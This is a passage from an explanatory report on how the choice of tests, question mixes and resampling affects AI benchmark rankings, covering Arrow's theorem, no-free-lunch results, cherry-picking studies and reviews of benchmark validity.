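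Retesting removes only the effects of luck, but some differences between models are real and specific to a test. Two models may have the same average score across 20 tests even though one is better at chemistry and the other at law. If the developer of the first model reports only the chemistry tests, anyone who repeats them will find the same lead. The scores are accurate, but it is a mistake to treat them as evidence about the other tests.

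### Tests as voters

Developers could try to avoid arguments about weights by treating each test as a voter that ranks the models. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that every method of combining such rankings has a flaw. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, apply the theorem to benchmark suites, with tasks as the voters and models as the candidates. With at least three tasks and three models, no method based on ranks can meet all of these conditions:

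- No single task always determines the final order.
- If every task puts one model above another, so does the final ranking.
- The order of two models depends only on how the tasks rank those two, so adding a third model can't reverse it.
- The method works for every possible combination of task rankings.

Suites that average ranks or count wins usually fail the condition about adding a model. In an example from Zhang and Hardt, nine tasks rank models X, Y and Z, and then a fourth model, N, joins them:

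| Number of tasks | Order before | Order after |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | X, Y, Z | X, Y, N, Z |
| 3 | Y, Z, X | Y, N, Z, X |
| 2 | Z, X, Y | Z, X, Y, N |

Before N arrives, X and Y each win ten of their 18 pairwise contests, so they tie. Y then beats N on all nine tasks, but X beats N on only six. Y moves ahead by 19 wins to 16, although no task has changed its ranking of X and Y. (Zhang and Hardt give X 17 wins, a slip that doesn't affect the order.)

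Averaging scores avoids this problem, because a model's average doesn't depend on which other models are in the comparison. But a task with scores from 20 to 80 then influences the overall ranking far more than one with scores from 88 to 92. To see how much this matters, Zhang and Hardt considered replacing some of a task's correct answers with random ones. This shrinks the gaps between models without changing their expected order on the task, so it in effect gives the task less weight. They then searched for the combination of changes that would most disrupt the overall ranking.

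They compared this sensitivity with diversity, which is 0 if all tasks rank the models identically and close to 1 if the rankings look random. These are their results for three suites that average scores:

| Suite | Diversity | Model pairs reversed | Largest move, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE | 0.13 | 12% | 33% |
| GLUE | 0.16 | 11% | 72% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 0.82 | 54% | 86% |

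Suites with more diverse tasks were generally less stable. Diversity correlated with the share of reversed pairs at 0.96 for suites that average scores and 0.61 for suites that use ranks. In the rank-based suites, the disruption came from adding weaker models.

In these worst cases, the search could randomize 99% or more of a task's answers, which changes the relative weights by a factor of at least 100. No reasonable designer would do that. But even when at least half of each task's answers had to stay the same, the search reversed 13% of pairs on the Open LLM Leaderboard and moved one of the 100 models about 45 places.

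Some trade-off between diversity and stability is unavoidable. If all the tasks rank the models the same way, their weights don't matter, but the suite is no more informative than a single task. A diverse suite covers more skills, but its tasks are more likely to favor different models, so the winner can depend on the weights. This instability is a reason to look at the separate scores rather than to prefer a narrower suite.

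Arrow's theorem also assumes that the tasks could rank the models in any combination of ways, which is unrealistic. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) looks for patterns that make consistent rankings possible. The voters are different measures of performance on the same task, such as accuracy and speed, and one model beats another if most measures favor it. This can produce a cycle, as it did on the formal logic questions in MMLU, where GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4.

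Majority voting can't produce cycles if the number of measures is odd and the models can be placed on a line, such as from small to large, where each measure ranks models lower the further they are in either direction from a single best point. Gordienko and colleagues checked almost 200,000 combinations of models, measures and MMLU subjects. Majority voting gave a consistent order in 94% of them, compared with 67% for random rankings. The order was always consistent with three measures of accuracy, but only 81% of the time with one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency.

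Many of the comparisons involved only three to five models, and larger sets were less likely to have the patterns that guarantee a consistent order. The study also doesn't test how often different tasks produce cycles, which is the case that matters most for benchmark suites. Even a consistent ranking depends on which measures are included. Three measures of accuracy, for example, agree mainly because they measure almost the same thing.

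### No free lunch

All models come out equal when their scores are averaged over every possible task, so averaging this way can't replace choosing tests. Suppose a model has to answer three yes-or-no questions it has never seen. There are eight possible answer keys. Whatever the model answers, it gets three right on one key, two right on three keys, one right on three keys and none right on the last. If all eight keys are equally likely, every model averages 1.5 correct answers.

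The no-free-lunch theorems generalize this result. David Wolpert published the first of them in the 1990s. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), he explains that all learning algorithms have the same average performance on unseen cases if every possible problem is equally likely. An algorithm that does better than another on some problems must do worse on the rest by the same total amount.

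Researchers normally try several algorithms on data held back from training and choose the one that does best. Averaged over all possible problems, choosing the one that does worst works equally well. If every possible problem were equally likely, a high benchmark score would be no reason to expect good results on new tasks.

Real problems, however, aren't a uniform sample of all possible ones. In *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Igel and Toussaint discuss the exact condition for problems that involve searching for the best option. All search methods do equally well on a set of equally likely problems only if the set is closed under permutation, which means that shuffling which option has which value in any of its problems always produces a problem that is also in the set. Sets of real problems rarely meet this condition. On a map of hills, for example, neighboring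 points have similar heights, and shuffling the heights would remove that similarity.

*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) makes a similar point about learning. The Kolmogorov complexity of some data is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Almost all random data is incompressible. At most about one random bit string in 500,000 has a program 20 bits shorter than the string. Real datasets are usually very compressible because they contain patterns.

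Goldblum and colleagues also found that different kinds of data share enough structure for one type of model to learn from them. They rearranged tables of data, such as records for predicting airline delays, into images and gave them to neural networks designed for vision. The networks still learned patterns that provably carried over to new cases. Language models also preferred simple number sequences, even before training. These results make it plausible that one model can be better than another across a wide range of real tasks, but they don't show that any particular benchmark identifies the better model.

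Wolpert accepts that real problems aren't uniformly distributed, but argues that this alone isn't enough to choose an algorithm. An algorithm does well if it suits the distribution of problems it is used on, and as many distributions favor one algorithm as favor its rival. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) proves that some algorithms do have an advantage if simpler problems are more likely. Wolpert's answer to arguments of this type is that their conclusions depend on the distribution assumed. Both sides therefore accept that some algorithms are better than others once one has specified which problems are likely.

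### A universal measure of intelligence

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a distribution over every task that a computer could generate. *Universal Intelligence* (2007) defines an agent's intelligence as its performance across all computable environments, with more weight on simple ones:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward there, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program for it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight in the sum. Nobody can calculate the sum exactly, but it is a serious attempt at a definition that doesn't depend on anyone's selection of tests.

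Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence still depends on the choice of programming language or, more formally, of the reference machine that runs the programs. An environment that takes a long program in one language may take a very short one in another. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that changing the machine can change which of two agents scores higher, but they expected the effect to be small for simple machines and highly intelligent agents.

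*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how large the effect can be. AIXI is a theoretical agent designed to get the highest possible score when it and the measure use the same reference machine. Leike and Hutter constructed an environment that gives zero reward forever after AIXI's first action and maximum reward forever after any other first action. Some reference machines give this environment 99.9% of the weight. When the measure uses such a machine, AIXI scores at most 0.001, and the best agents score at least 0.999. A similar method can make almost any agent nearly optimal, including one that does nothing.

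Dominance doesn't help with choosing tests either, because Leike and Hutter proved that no agent dominates another across all computable environments. Whenever two agents act differently, some environment rewards one action forever and punishes the other, so a model can dominate other models only on a limited set of tasks.

The machines in these proofs are contrived, and ordinary ones may give sensible results. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) turned the definition into a practical test by running agents in environments generated by random programs. The first simple machine the researchers tried worked as they had hoped, and minor changes to it made little difference, though they described this as a single data point. Researchers also have no agreed way to decide which machines are natural. One could require that a short program translate between the chosen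 machine and a standard one, but Leike and Hutter point out that someone then has to choose the standard.

The preference for simplicity is also open to question. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that an agent's score depends almost entirely on environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, even though almost all environments are more complex than that. Someone who wants help with medical research has little reason to care how an agent performs in tiny artificial environments.

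### Stating which tasks matter

Despite these results, a ranking can still be meaningful, because people use models for particular tasks. In the opening example, a company whose work is half like the first test and a quarter like each of the others should choose model A, while a company with equal amounts of all three should choose model B. Each ranking is correct for that company's work if the scores are accurate and the tests resemble the work.

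An approximate description of the work is often enough. If the second and third kinds of work are equally common, B is the better choice whenever the first kind makes up less than 39% of the total. A company that estimates that share at between 20% and 35% doesn't need a more exact figure. If its estimate runs from 30% to 50%, the scores don't determine which is better, and the company would learn more from examining its own work than from more precise benchmark scores.

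To support a claim that a model is more capable in general, a developer would have to say which range of tasks it means and then draw tests from that range by a rule that doesn't depend on the results. Readers could disagree with the range, but they would know what the average score estimates.

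## Recomputing rankings with different tests

To see how much the choice of tests matters, researchers can take a finished table of scores, change which tests count, and check whether the winner changes. No model has to run again, and every score stays the same, so any change in the ranking must come from the choice of tests. But this method can't cover tests missing from the table, so it may understate how much the choice matters if a developer chose the table's contents.

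What such a study shows depends on how the researchers pick the tests. If they try every combination or draw tests at random, they learn how often an innocent choice would change the ranking. If they search for the combination that most helps one model, they learn how much a dishonest developer could get away with. (A later section covers a random check of this kind on a scale that combines many benchmarks, from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025).)

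### The benchmark lottery

The term "task selection bias" comes from *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021). The paper's main example uses the scores of 55 models on the eight tasks of SuperGLUE. Dehghani and colleagues averaged each model's scores over every possible set of four tasks. The 70 sets produced six different winners and nearly 60 different orders for the top three.

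Two models swapping places is enough to make a new order, so the 60 orders are less alarming than they sound. 49 of the 55 models never came first, whichever four tasks counted. The models were also unusually alike, and a different choice of tasks can easily reverse small differences between models. Most were variants of the transformer, the standard design for language models, that changed details such as how the network normalizes its internal values.

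Dehghani and colleagues found more disagreement in other fields. They compared the ranking on each single task with the ranking on the whole suite, using Kendall's τ. If there are no ties, their averages imply these shares of reversed model pairs:

| Suite | Models | Tasks | Average τ | Pairs reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VTAB (images) | 32 | 19 | 0.60 | 20% |
| RL Unplugged, Atari games | 7 | 46 | 0.49 | 26% |
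| RL Unplugged, simulated control | 7 | 9 | 0.54 | 23% |

Comparing a single task with the full suite is a harsh test, since few people would judge a game-playing system on one game. Rankings from groups of tasks agreed better with the full suite's ranking. For example, the ranking from VTAB's group of scene-structure tasks had a τ of about 0.7, so it reversed the order of about 15% of pairs. Even so, each of VTAB's three groups had a different winner.

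Long Range Arena, a suite for models that process long inputs, shows how an average can favor a model that does fairly well on every task. The model with the best overall score among the 11 entrants didn't come first on any of the five tasks that Dehghani and colleagues list. They also list four overall results that each leave out one task, and the winner changed in two of them. Someone who needed a model for only one of these tasks would have done better to ignore the overall ranking.

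### Cherry-picking on purpose

In *The UCR Time Series Archive*, Dau, Bagnall and colleagues (2018) made a bad method look good to show how easy it is. They used the archive they maintain, a collection of datasets for classifying measurements over time, such as heartbeats. The usual baseline gives a new series the label of the most similar labelled series. Their "new" method did the same after deleting the first quarter of every series.

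On a selection of 20 datasets, all ones where throwing away data happened to help, the new method made fewer errors than the baseline every time, by an average of 2.7 percentage points. Across all 85 datasets, it beat the baseline by at least one point only 19 times. On one medical dataset, its accuracy fell by 23 points.

*A Simple Way to Deal with Cherry-picking* (Komiyama and Maehara, 2018) compared logistic regression, a simple method that adds up weighted inputs, with gradient-boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees. The trees did better on average across 66 datasets. But reporting only the five datasets that most favored logistic regression could make it look better, with a p-value of about 0.0026. If the methods were equally good and the datasets had not been selected for their results, a standard test would give a result this strong only about once in 400 tries.

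To catch this, they also proposed that an inspector run both methods on five randomly chosen datasets and check whether the reported advantage is much larger than the advantage on those datasets. This detected the bias in 959 of 1,000 trials. Outsiders could do the same with language models by drawing benchmarks at random from a pool that the developer didn't assemble. But five benchmarks might be too few if the developer's selection exaggerated the gain only slightly.

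Reporting many tests does not rule out cherry-picking if the developer had many more to choose from. Komiyama and Maehara proved that, with enough datasets, someone can publish results on nearly half of them and still make a worthless method look significantly better. The risk of a misleading result depends on the share of tests that the developer left out.

In *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024) tested how many of 13 methods for forecasting quantities such as sales, tourism and road traffic could be made to look like the best through the choice of datasets. Studies of new forecasting methods typically use between three and six datasets. A researcher free to choose four could make any one of six methods rank first, and any one of ten rank in the top three. With three datasets, those counts rise to seven and 12.

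Using six datasets instead of three reduced the risk of wrongly naming a method the best by about 40%, but ten of the 13 methods could still reach the top three. Older statistical methods were generally less sensitive to the choice of datasets than newer neural networks. One network, Informer, could rank first on a selection of five datasets even though its rank on single datasets varied from first to last.

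When they chose four tests, Roque and colleagues found six possible winners among 13 forecasting methods, and Dehghani and colleagues found six among 55 models. The share may be smaller for the models because forecasting methods suit different kinds of data, while a model that is good at one SuperGLUE task tends to be good at the others. Cherry-picking works best when tests disagree, and Zhang and Hardt's measure of diversity, described in the previous section, was only 0.13 for SuperGLUE.

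None of these demonstrations shows how often researchers cherry-pick. Dau and colleagues mention a study that used only 17 of their datasets and explained that its method was slow on large ones. They approve of this, but they object when a study gives no reason, because readers then can't tell whether the researchers chose the datasets before or after seeing the results.

### The mix of questions inside a benchmark

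A benchmark is itself a selection of questions, and its name may be a poor guide to what they cover. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2026) introduces BenchHub, a database of 839,000 questions from 54 benchmarks in ten languages. A language model labels each question by subject and by the skill it requires. Of the English questions, 65.1% fell outside the subjects their benchmark's makers advertised. For example, some questions in ToolBench, a test of using software tools, require knowledge of past basketball teams. The labeling model gets the subject wrong about 13% of the time, which can explain only a small part of the mismatch.

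Tests with the same purpose can also have very different mixes of subjects. Humanities and social science make up more than half of MMLU but only 25.5% of the prompts in Chatbot Arena. The Korean version of MMLU is 76.1% STEM, so a model that scores lower on it than on the English version may be weak at science rather than at Korean.

BenchHub then tested 15 open-weight models with between 4 billion and 80 billion parameters. In 31 of the 105 pairs of models (29.5%), the model that scored higher on science questions scored lower on art and sports. A typical model's best and worst ranks across the six subject areas were five places apart.

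Few people would choose a model for general use by testing it only on art and sports, so the developers also drew sets of 1,000 questions in four more realistic mixes. One mix was random, one was balanced across subjects, and two matched the proportions of existing tests, including Chatbot Arena. A model's accuracy varied by an average of 3.4 points between the mixes, which is enough to reverse many close comparisons but not those with large gaps.

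*Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* also reports that 53.3% of comparisons showed a statistically significant shift in a model's ranks between two mixes. This percentage doesn't show how large the shifts were, because with 100 sets drawn for each mix, even a small shift in average rank can be significant. Drawing more sets would probably have raised the percentage.

Choosing questions for a particular use sometimes changed which model ranked first. When the developers chose questions suited to a legal chatbot, the top two models swapped places, although both belong to Alibaba's Qwen3 family. For a guide to traditional Korean arts, the top two stayed the same and only lower ranks changed. A company choosing between close competitors could therefore benefit from a tailored test, even if a general one would have given it a reasonable shortlist.

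### Redrawing the questions

Even when the tests and the mix of subjects are fixed, the model that does best on one set of questions may not do best on another. *The Leaderboard Lottery*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, measures this on data modeled on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open-weight models. The researchers repeatedly redrew the prompts and checked whether the model in first place was also the one with the highest accuracy over the whole population of prompts. The two matched between 0% and 58% of the time, depending on the task.

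A claim that one model is the best depends on every other model's score too, but the usual margin of error describes only that model's score. When hundreds of models are compared, some are likely to have scored well by luck. *The Leaderboard Lottery* therefore uses an established method called multiple comparisons with the best, which gives a set of plausible winners.

The method redraws the prompts many times and gives all models the same prompts in each draw, so a hard draw lowers every model's score. This shows how much the gaps between models vary by chance. The method then sets a margin wide enough to allow for chance in all the comparisons at once, and removes only models that trail the leader by more than that. If the leader scores 70% and the margin is two points, for example, every model above 68% remains a possible winner. The remaining models should include the true best one at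 least 95% of the time. Between eight and 35 models remained on each of the six leaderboard tasks.

These results are less damaging than "0%" makes them sound. If 20 models are almost equally good, the best will come first only about one time in 20, but someone who picks another of the 20 gets one almost as good. The results undermine the claim that one model is the best, but a model near the top may still be better than one near the bottom.

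In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) resampled the tasks in 14 benchmarks and looked at both the leaders and the rest of the ranking. In their February 2026 version of the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, where each entry is a model with its scaffold, two entries tied for first place with 79.2%. In a new sample of tasks, those two had a 30.5% and a 29.0% chance of coming first, and the third-place entry had a 26.4% chance.

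Each redraw used 268 tasks instead of 500, because full-size redraws can give misleading results when models are tied. In simulations, Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, found that intervals from such redraws contained a model's true rank 98% of the time without ties but only 66% with them.

Xu and colleagues then grouped entries whose plausible ranks overlapped. On SWE-bench Verified, this put 13 of the 173 entries in the top group, or 24 if each entry's range of ranks has to cover 95% of the redraws instead of 80%. Either way, the benchmark separates the leaders from most of the field but can't identify a single winner. The whole leaderboard had 15 distinct groups.

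They also estimated that luck had inflated the two leaders' scores by 0.9 points. The top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times during 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than that, so many announcements of a new record were weak evidence of progress. But together the increases raised the top score by at least 5.6 points, because the median increase was 0.8 points and seven were therefore at least that large. Luck of this kind can explain only a small part of that rise, although contamination could explain more.

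Neuhof and Benjamini estimate where a model would rank on a task that isn't in the suite. For each existing task, they find the range of ranks consistent with the noise. They then combine the ranges across tasks, discarding a certain number of extreme results at each end. If the new task comes from the same population as the old ones, the probability that the combined range contains the model's rank is at least one minus the chosen error rate.

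This method shows that a small suite can establish little about a new test. With 14 tests, discarding just one extreme result at each end gives an error rate of about 27%, plus any error within the individual tasks. A lower error rate requires a range from the model's best plausible rank to its worst.

Searching for the most damaging change to the data gives a very different impression of a ranking from redrawing the data at random. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (Huang et al., 2026) showed that removing the most influential 0.003% of votes, or three in every 100,000, could change the top model on Chatbot Arena. This shows that the top two models were almost tied, but not that the whole ranking was fragile. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) gives a method for finding the set of plausible winners, which contained only one model when the method was applied to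 Arena data. The two studies probably used data from different periods, one with a near tie at the top and the other with a clear leader.

### Close races and large gaps

The largest recalculation covers 4,576 models on the six benchmarks of the Open LLM Leaderboard. *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) reranked the models using 10,000 random sets of weights for the benchmarks. The model that led under equal weights lost first place in 38% of the trials, and 23 different models came first at least once. When the weights stayed fairly close to equal, the leader changed in 12% of trials.

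The 23 models that came first in at least one trial are about 0.5% of the total. When Sha and Zhao removed one benchmark, MMLU-Pro, the leader fell to fourth, but nine of the top ten models stayed in the top ten. The τ between the two rankings was 0.946, which means that fewer than 3% of model pairs changed order. Removing three of the six benchmarks, leaving the three that overlapped least, changed the order of about 8% of pairs, and only five of the original top ten models stayed in the top ten.

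Studies of 2026 models show the same contrast between close scores and clear leads. *DashArena* (2026) compares eight models on building interactive dashboards. Removing any one topic reversed the order of at most two of the 28 model pairs, and no model moved more than two places. *Omni2Web* (2026) tests website development from audiovisual material in three tracks. When its developers repeatedly resampled the pages, the leader kept first place 99.99% of the time on one track and 98.63% on another, but only 55.67% on the third. Reweighting the parts of the score had a larger effect in the middle of the table, moving one model from thirteenth to fifth.

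When leading companies' models are close, their ranking can also depend on which skill is tested. In *K-Bench* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 handled real requests from scientists, and three AI judges scored the results. Sol won 39.0% of the comparisons, Opus won 21.9%, and the rest were ties. Sol led on seven of the eight dimensions, but on tool use Opus won 73% of the comparisons that weren't ties. Anthropic could therefore have shown a clear win by reporting only tool use. Sol's overall lead is somewhat uncertain, because Sol was one of the judges and scored Opus 1.8 points lower than the other two did.

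The same method can be applied to the seven tests in Anthropic's launch table that have scores for Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon. There are 127 possible combinations of one or more of these tests. With equal weights, Fable has the highest average in 125 of them. Gemini leads in the other two, which are AutomationBench alone and AutomationBench with Chartography. Second place depends more on the choice of tests, with Gemini averaging higher than Astra in 102 combinations and lower in 25. Fable's lead holds for almost any selection of these tests, but Anthropic chose which tests went into the table.

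A choice of tests is more likely to reverse a comparison when the average gap between two models is small relative to how much the gap varies from test to test. Suppose the stronger model leads by an average of one standard deviation of the gap, and the gaps are independent and normally distributed. With four tests chosen at random, the weaker model comes out ahead only about 2% of the time. But if a developer picks the four tests out of 20 that most favor the weaker model, its results relative to the stronger model will be about 1.3 standard deviations better than average, which is usually enough to put it ahead. If the average lead is two standard deviations, even picking tests this way rarely works.

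That matters for comparisons between generations of models, where the gaps are often large. No published study seems to have recalculated the rankings of successive frontier models with many different sets of tests. The SWE-bench Pro scores in the first section are a small example. GPT-5 beat the older GPT-4o by a wide margin on both sets of tasks, so no weighting of the two could put GPT-4o ahead. Reversing the order would take at least one test on which the older model wins, and probably several.

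Sha and Zhao provide indirect evidence by comparing models of different sizes on MATH, a set of competition problems, and MuSR, which tests reasoning about long stories. Among 111 well-known models with 14 to 35 billion parameters, those that did better on MATH tended to do worse on MuSR (rank correlation −0.68). Across all 4,576 models, the correlation was about +0.5, and larger models generally did better on both. The choice between two models of similar size could therefore depend on which test is used, while a much larger model would probably do better on both.

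A large gap between two models' average scores can come from a single test. GPT-6 Astra scored about 92 points higher than its predecessor on ARC-AGI-3. In a plain average of ten tests, that difference alone would put it 9.2 points ahead, and the older model would have to lead by an average of more than ten points on the other nine to catch up. It therefore helps to check how many tests improved as well as how much the average did.

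Comparisons between generations can also fail because the models were run with different scaffolds, even when the tests are the same. On the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard that Xu and colleagues used, Claude 4 Sonnet scored 76.8% with a scaffold from the software company EPAM. The newer Claude 4.5 Opus got the same score with a scaffold called mini-SWE-agent, but 79.2% with two others. A fair comparison of the two models would have to use the same scaffold for both.

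## Expert reviews of what benchmarks measure

Recomputing a ranking with different tests shows how much the choice of tests matters, but not whether each test measures what its name suggests. A test called "reasoning" might produce a stable ranking of models by how much chemistry they have memorized. To find out what a test measures, someone has to examine its questions, its scoring and the claims people base on it.

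### The museum of everything

"AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark", by Raji and colleagues, argues that researchers are wrong to present a benchmark as a test of general ability. A dataset is finite, and particular people made it at a particular time, so in their view it can't stand for "language understanding" or "vision" as a whole. The title comes from a 1974 children's book in which the Sesame Street character Grover visits a museum, and the paper compares these benchmarks to that museum. It is supposed to contain everything in the whole wide world, but its last door, marked "Everything Else", leads outside.

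Much of their evidence concerns how benchmark makers chose the tasks. GLUE's makers asked colleagues informally for ideas, received 30 proposals and narrowed them down mainly by practical criteria, such as licensing, file formats and whether models still had room to improve. One would expect the tasks in a test of general language understanding to follow instead from some theory of what understanding involves. ImageNet, the best-known test of image recognition, took its categories from 12 branches of a database of English words that linguists had built for another purpose. In its 2011 version, 45% of the images came from the United States. Yet when a Microsoft model beat the human baseline on SuperGLUE, the company called this "an important milestone toward general AI".

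Raji and colleagues don't think larger benchmarks would solve the problem of measuring general ability. The better argument for this view is that nobody has a list of the tasks general ability covers, so there is nothing to draw a fair sample from. The finite size of datasets isn't a sufficient reason on its own. Pollsters can learn about millions of voters by asking a thousand, because they know which population they are sampling and have a rule for drawing from it.

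Raji and colleagues argue that early benchmarks for speech recognition and machine translation worked because each test closely matched a job that people wanted done, and they want researchers to return to concrete tasks of this kind. For broader abilities, they suggest other methods:

- Test suites that deliberately cover each type of input, instead of whatever mix the data happened to contain.
- Error analysis, which can reveal, for example, that a translation system often fails on sentences with a negation.
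- Separate results for different groups. One audit of facial analysis software found the highest error rates for darker-skinned women, which the average had hidden.
- Ablation, which removes parts of a system one at a time to see what each contributes.

These methods rarely produce a winner, which Raji and colleagues see as an advantage. Benchmarks were originally marks that surveyors used to map terrain, not to rank competitors. But a company that needs one model must still decide how to weigh one kind of error against another, even with detailed error reports on five candidates.

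### From a score to a claim

Social scientists have long had to measure things nobody can observe directly, such as ideology and democracy. *Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) applies a framework from political science to AI. According to *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities* (2024), Adcock and Collier, who devised the framework, thought their field paid too little attention to whether its measurements reflected the intended concepts. The framework separates the four levels described in the first section: the broad concept, a precise definition, the instrument and the measurements.

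Writing down the definition separately lets more people criticize it. A mathematics teacher can object that a definition of mathematical reasoning leaves out proofs without reading the scoring code, and a programmer can find a bug in the code without having a view on what reasoning is. If the makers never state their definition, critics have to guess it from the questions.

The makers then need evidence that the scores mean what they should. Besides the kinds of validity introduced earlier, Wallach and colleagues recommend checking whether the scores predict anything outside the test (predictive validity) and whether they confirm what is already known about the concept (hypothesis validity). They also recommend checking the effects of using the test, such as which work it encourages.

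Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Measurement to Meaning* that a benchmark's validity depends on the claim it is used to support. The same score can be good evidence for one claim and poor evidence for another. They quote the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, who wrote in 1955, "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a brief for policymakers by some of the same researchers, reduces the method to three questions: what someone is claiming, what they tested, and whether the two match.

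The evidence required depends on how far the claim goes beyond the test. Salaudeen and colleagues illustrate this with GPQA, the test of hard science questions, which Anthropic presented in 2024 as a measure of graduate-level reasoning:

| Claim based on a GPQA score | Evidence needed | Evidence in the original GPQA paper |
|---|---|---|
| The model can answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry | The questions cover these subjects well, and the results hold for other sets of questions | Experts wrote the questions and do better on them than non-experts, but there is no comparison with other science tests |
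| The model can answer scientific questions in general | Scores predict results on other measures, such as graduate exams | Experts' scores give a standard of comparison, but nobody had tested what GPQA scores predict |
| The model is good at reasoning | Scores agree with other tests of reasoning and don't simply reflect knowledge | Non-experts took the test with access to Google, which is only an indirect check on the role of knowledge |

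The last column covers only what GPQA's makers reported. Other researchers can supply the missing evidence later, for example by checking which other tests' scores correlate with GPQA scores.

### One mathematics test, step by step

GSM8K, released in 2021, is a set of grade-school math word problems that each take several steps of basic arithmetic. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) uses it as a worked example.

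The test's makers described its problems as useful for probing a model's informal reasoning ability, and said that the difficulty comes from both reading comprehension and logical reasoning. A low score could therefore reflect weakness in either. Bean and colleagues suggest rating how much of each skill every problem requires. Other mathematics tests have different aims. Wallach and colleagues point out that MATH's makers were interested in problem-solving, while FrontierMath's were interested in what AI might contribute to mathematical research. A model could improve at one of these without improving at the others.

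The next step was choosing problems to represent the skill. GSM8K's writers worked from a varied set of starting points, and people checked the results. This allowed more control over the problems than borrowing an existing exam would have. For example, students sit AIME without calculators, so its examiners choose numbers that are easy to work with. A high AIME score is therefore weaker evidence that a model can solve problems with large or awkward numbers. GSM8K still doesn't repeat problems in different words, which would show whether a model depends on a particular phrasing.

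GSM8K is scored by comparing the model's final answer with the correct number. This is easy and objective, but it rewards bad reasoning that happens to reach the right number and penalizes arithmetic slips in otherwise good reasoning. Measuring reasoning as a series of valid steps would require marking the steps. GSM8K's creators gave their own model a calculator to reduce the effect of slips, but scores from tests without one aren't comparable. Bean and colleagues would instead let models answer with an expression, such as 12 × 7 + 5, and have the scoring program calculate the result.

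Finally, someone has to decide how far to generalize from a GSM8K score. The most modest claim is that the model can solve new problems of the same kind. Even this claim needs checking, because scores fell significantly when researchers tested models on a new set of similar problems, probably because of contamination. Claiming that the model is also good at textbook algebra would require evidence that models with higher GSM8K scores do better at algebra.

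A claim about reasoning in general would need much more, including evidence that the scores agree with other tests of reasoning and don't depend on irrelevant factors. Wallach and colleagues warn that results on some mathematics tests correlate with how often particular numbers appear in the training data, which should have nothing to do with reasoning. Bean and colleagues conclude that GSM8K is generally valid as a test of grade-school mathematics, but that its makers should have explained more clearly how such problems relate to logical reasoning.

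### A review of 445 benchmarks

To see how often benchmark makers deal with these issues, Bean and colleagues collected 46,114 papers from 2018 to 2024 from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. They searched titles and abstracts for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model", which left 2,189 papers. They then used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to remove papers that weren't about what language models can do, that didn't introduce a benchmark with results, or that required audio or video. Twenty-nine expert reviewers read the remaining 522 and kept the 445 that presented a new or substantially changed benchmark.

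One reviewer answered a list of questions about each paper, covering what the benchmark was meant to measure, its tasks, its scoring and the authors' claims. These are some of the results:

| What the paper did | Share of the 445 |
|---|---|
| Defined what the benchmark was meant to measure | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence that the benchmark was valid | 53.4% |
| Compared it with other benchmarks of similar abilities | 35.2% |
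| Compared models with people | 32.4% |
| Chose at least some tasks at random from a defined range | 17.1% |
| Used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

About one in five papers did not define what they measured. Among those that did, the reviewers considered 47.8% of the definitions contested, meaning that the term has many possible definitions or no clear one. Only about 41% of all the papers therefore gave a widely accepted definition.

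Only 12.3% of the benchmarks relied entirely on material that was easy to get, but another 27.0% used some. The total is therefore about 39%, and the 27% that *EvalSafetyGap* cites is too low. The low figure for random sampling is less of a problem than it seems, because more than half of the benchmarks (55.2%) used at least some targeted sampling, in which the makers define a range of tasks and deliberately choose items to cover it. Targeted sampling can represent a skill well, although it doesn't justify the usual formula for the margin of error.

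The lack of statistics is harder to excuse, because calculating a margin of error takes almost no work. In 84% of the papers, readers had no statistics to help them judge whether a two-point difference between models could be due to chance.

The figures depend on the reviewers' judgment. For 46 of the papers, a second reviewer answered the questions independently. The average agreement was 0.524, where 0 is the level expected from random answers and 1 is perfect agreement. For a yes-or-no question, this means the same answer about 76% of the time. Inconsistent reviewing is unlikely to explain large differences, such as that between 78.2% and 16.0%, but differences of a few percentage points mean little.

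Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations for people who build benchmarks:

1. Define what the benchmark measures and what it leaves out. If the ability has several parts, measure them separately.
2. Measure only that ability. For example, if answers have to be in a strict format, test separately whether the model can produce the format.
3. Choose tasks that represent the whole range, preferably by random or stratified sampling, and include variations in wording.
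4. When reusing an older dataset, report its weaknesses and compare results on the old and new versions.
5. Prepare for contamination by testing for it and keeping some questions private.
6. Report the sample size and the uncertainty in the scores, and use statistical methods to compare models.
7. Analyze the errors to find out whether models fail because they lack the ability or for some unrelated reason.
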